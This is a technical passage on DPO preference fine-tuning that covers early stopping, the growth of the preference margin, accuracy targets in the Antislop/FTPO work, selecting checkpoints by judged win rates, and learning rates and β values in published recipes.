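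Average response length is easy to track once the model has written some answers. The first check must come early, because length grew rapidly at the start of Park and colleagues' HH-RLHF run. A stable length does not rule out other problems, such as repetition or agreement with the user.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B to avoid words and phrases it used far more often than human writers do. The main problem was repetition. With a list of 8,000 such patterns, DPO reduced a measure of vocabulary diversity to 74 per cent of its original value, and the score for long stories fell from 51.3 to 26.9.

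The damage barely affected scores on standard benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 88.8 to 86.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 59.0 to 57.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Long samples of the kind of text users will request are a better check than short exam answers.

### How early stopping limits the margin

DPO's loss on a single label has no finite minimum, but a finite run can increase the margin only so far. Consider one pair whose gradients g⁺ and g⁻ stay roughly constant during training, and let z = βm. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, z grows at the rate kσ(−z), where k = ηβ²‖g⁺ − g⁻‖². Starting from zero, after t steps it satisfies

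z + e^z − 1 = kt.

The model reaches 73 per cent confidence in the label (z = 1) when kt is 2.7, 88 per cent (z = 2) when kt is 8.4, and 98 per cent (z = 4) when kt is about 58. Stopping early prevents the last, slow increase in confidence. Because k contains the learning rate, halving that rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the margin almost unchanged, so a lower rate for the same number of steps has much the same effect as stopping early.

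IPO has a fixed target for the margin, whereas under early stopping the margin depends on how strongly a pair affects the weights and how many similar pairs push in the same direction. An isolated wrong label has little time to take effect, but many pairs reinforce a bias that annotators share, so it can take effect early, as the rapid growth in response length on HH-RLHF suggests. Stopping early enough to avoid such a bias may also prevent the model from learning much else.

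### Training to an accuracy target

Paech and colleagues used accuracy on the training pairs to decide when to stop training. In each pair, the rejected token was one with which the model had begun an overused phrase, and the chosen token was a plausible alternative at the same position. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the model gave the chosen token a higher probability than the rejected one.

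Unlike the accuracy of the implicit reward, this measure does not correct for the reference model. It probably starts well below 50 per cent, since the model itself had picked the rejected tokens. An accuracy of 40 per cent can therefore mean that the model has learned a lot.

In one study, Gemma-3-12B was trained on a list of 1,000 unwanted patterns. With DPO, the model's writing quality fell sharply beyond about 40 per cent accuracy. The study's own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), reached nearly 100 per cent with little loss of quality. Raising DPO's β to 1.0 kept the loss of quality below 1 per cent but weakened learning, so that DPO removed 74.7 per cent of the unwanted patterns, compared with 94.4 per cent for FTPO.

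The paper's main comparison trained both methods to 85 per cent accuracy, more than twice the level at which DPO's decline began in this test. In that comparison, DPO's writing score fell from 67.8 to between 54.6 and 63.0, depending on the length of the list. A DPO model stopped at 40 per cent would probably have written better, though it might have removed fewer of the patterns. The comparison shows that FTPO tolerates long training better than DPO does, but not how far FTPO would beat DPO if each were stopped at its best point.

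FTPO is stable largely because it stops pushing up a chosen token's logit, or score before conversion to a probability, once it exceeds the rejected token's by 2. It also penalises movement away from the reference model's logits.

Paech and colleagues tested the limit by raising it to 16, which effectively switched it off. Both versions stopped training at 95 per cent ranking accuracy, but the writing score was 67.9 with the usual limit and 19.6 without it. The rejected tokens' logits fell by an average of 3.9 with the limit and 7.0 without it. Two models with the same ranking accuracy can therefore write very differently, so an accuracy target is safe only for a training setup that someone has already checked by reading or judging its output.

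### Stopping on judged answers

Barla and colleagues conclude that "early-stopping is not an option" for DPO. They argue that developers cannot monitor the win rate during training and that the validation loss is a poor substitute. Their results support the claim about validation loss. However, they generated and judged answers at every epoch, which conflicts with their claim that the win rate cannot be monitored.

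For the 8-billion-parameter model, one such evaluation took about 30 minutes on an Nvidia GH200 processor, while an epoch of DPO took 3.61 hours. If training ran on the same hardware, evaluating the model after each epoch would add about 14 per cent to the training time. With the slower evaluation on an A100, the figure would be about 35 per cent. These timings are for PEPO's ensemble, and a single DPO model generates answers faster.

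A developer can also save checkpoints during training, judge them afterwards and keep the best. The checkpoints take up little storage in this setup, because training changed only small adapters with 0.5 to 1.5 per cent as many parameters as the full model. The main waste is the computation spent on training past the peak.

One evaluation per epoch may be too few, because some summarisation models peaked after a quarter of an epoch. Judging four times per epoch on all 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts would take about two hours on the GH200. Using about 200 prompts each time would take about as long in total as one full evaluation, but the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent would double from about 1.8 to 3.5 points. A faster search could start with widely spaced checkpoints and a few prompts, then use more prompts for the checkpoints near the apparent peak.

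Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If eight checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 2 points too high on average. Scores on the same prompts share some of their errors, so the real effect is usually smaller. Barla and colleagues use the same prompts to choose each method's best epoch and to report its win rate, which probably makes the published win rates slightly too high. Scoring the chosen epoch on a second set of prompts would give a fairer estimate.

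Testing on new prompts does not correct a judge's bias. If the judge favours long answers and the answers grow throughout training, it will tend to choose a checkpoint that is too late. The risk is smaller than when the judge's verdicts serve as training labels, because the judge only selects among existing checkpoints, and choosing one of eight uses at most three bits of information from it. Having people or a different judge compare the last few candidates would reveal some of this bias.

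More fundamentally, early stopping cannot improve on the best model the run produces. PEPO may reach a higher peak, and its plateau makes the exact stopping point less important. Comparing PEPO with the DPO checkpoint judged best, using fresh prompts and several training seeds, would separate these advantages. Barla and colleagues plot DPO's win rate for every epoch but leave plain DPO out of their table of best epochs.

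### Settings in published recipes

Published recipes often limit training to one or two epochs at a low learning rate. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO by average benchmark score. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint. The final models were trained for one epoch, with peak learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷.

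Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

−log σ((β/|y⁺|) · log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − (β/|y⁻|) · log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))).

Dividing by length changes the effective value of β. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used this loss with β = 5, one epoch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. This β is equivalent to 0.01 in ordinary DPO for two 500-token responses, and to 0.05 for two 100-token responses. So although β = 5 looks very cautious, it permits more drift in both cases than the common DPO setting of 0.1.

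For ordinary DPO, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used β = 0.1, two epochs and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The PEPO experiments used a rate 20 times higher, 10⁻⁵, though developers usually use higher rates when they train only adapters. The number of epochs before DPO's performance declined in the PEPO experiments is therefore a poor guide to how long to train when updating every weight.

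*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) varied the learning rate and β in one-epoch runs and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. Its UltraFeedback runs lasted about 469 steps, so to track changes during training it evaluated checkpoints every 48 steps and at the end. This gave about ten evaluations per epoch, enough to detect a peak after a quarter of the data.

The learning-rate schedule makes such a peak harder to use. In these runs the rate rose during the first tenth of training and then fell linearly. If it falls to zero, the first half of the run accounts for 72 per cent of the summed learning rate, so stopping halfway reduces the total by only 28 per cent. A new run with half as many steps and its own full schedule would reduce it by 50 per cent. The shorter run would generally produce a different model from the halfway checkpoint, so its answers need judging too.
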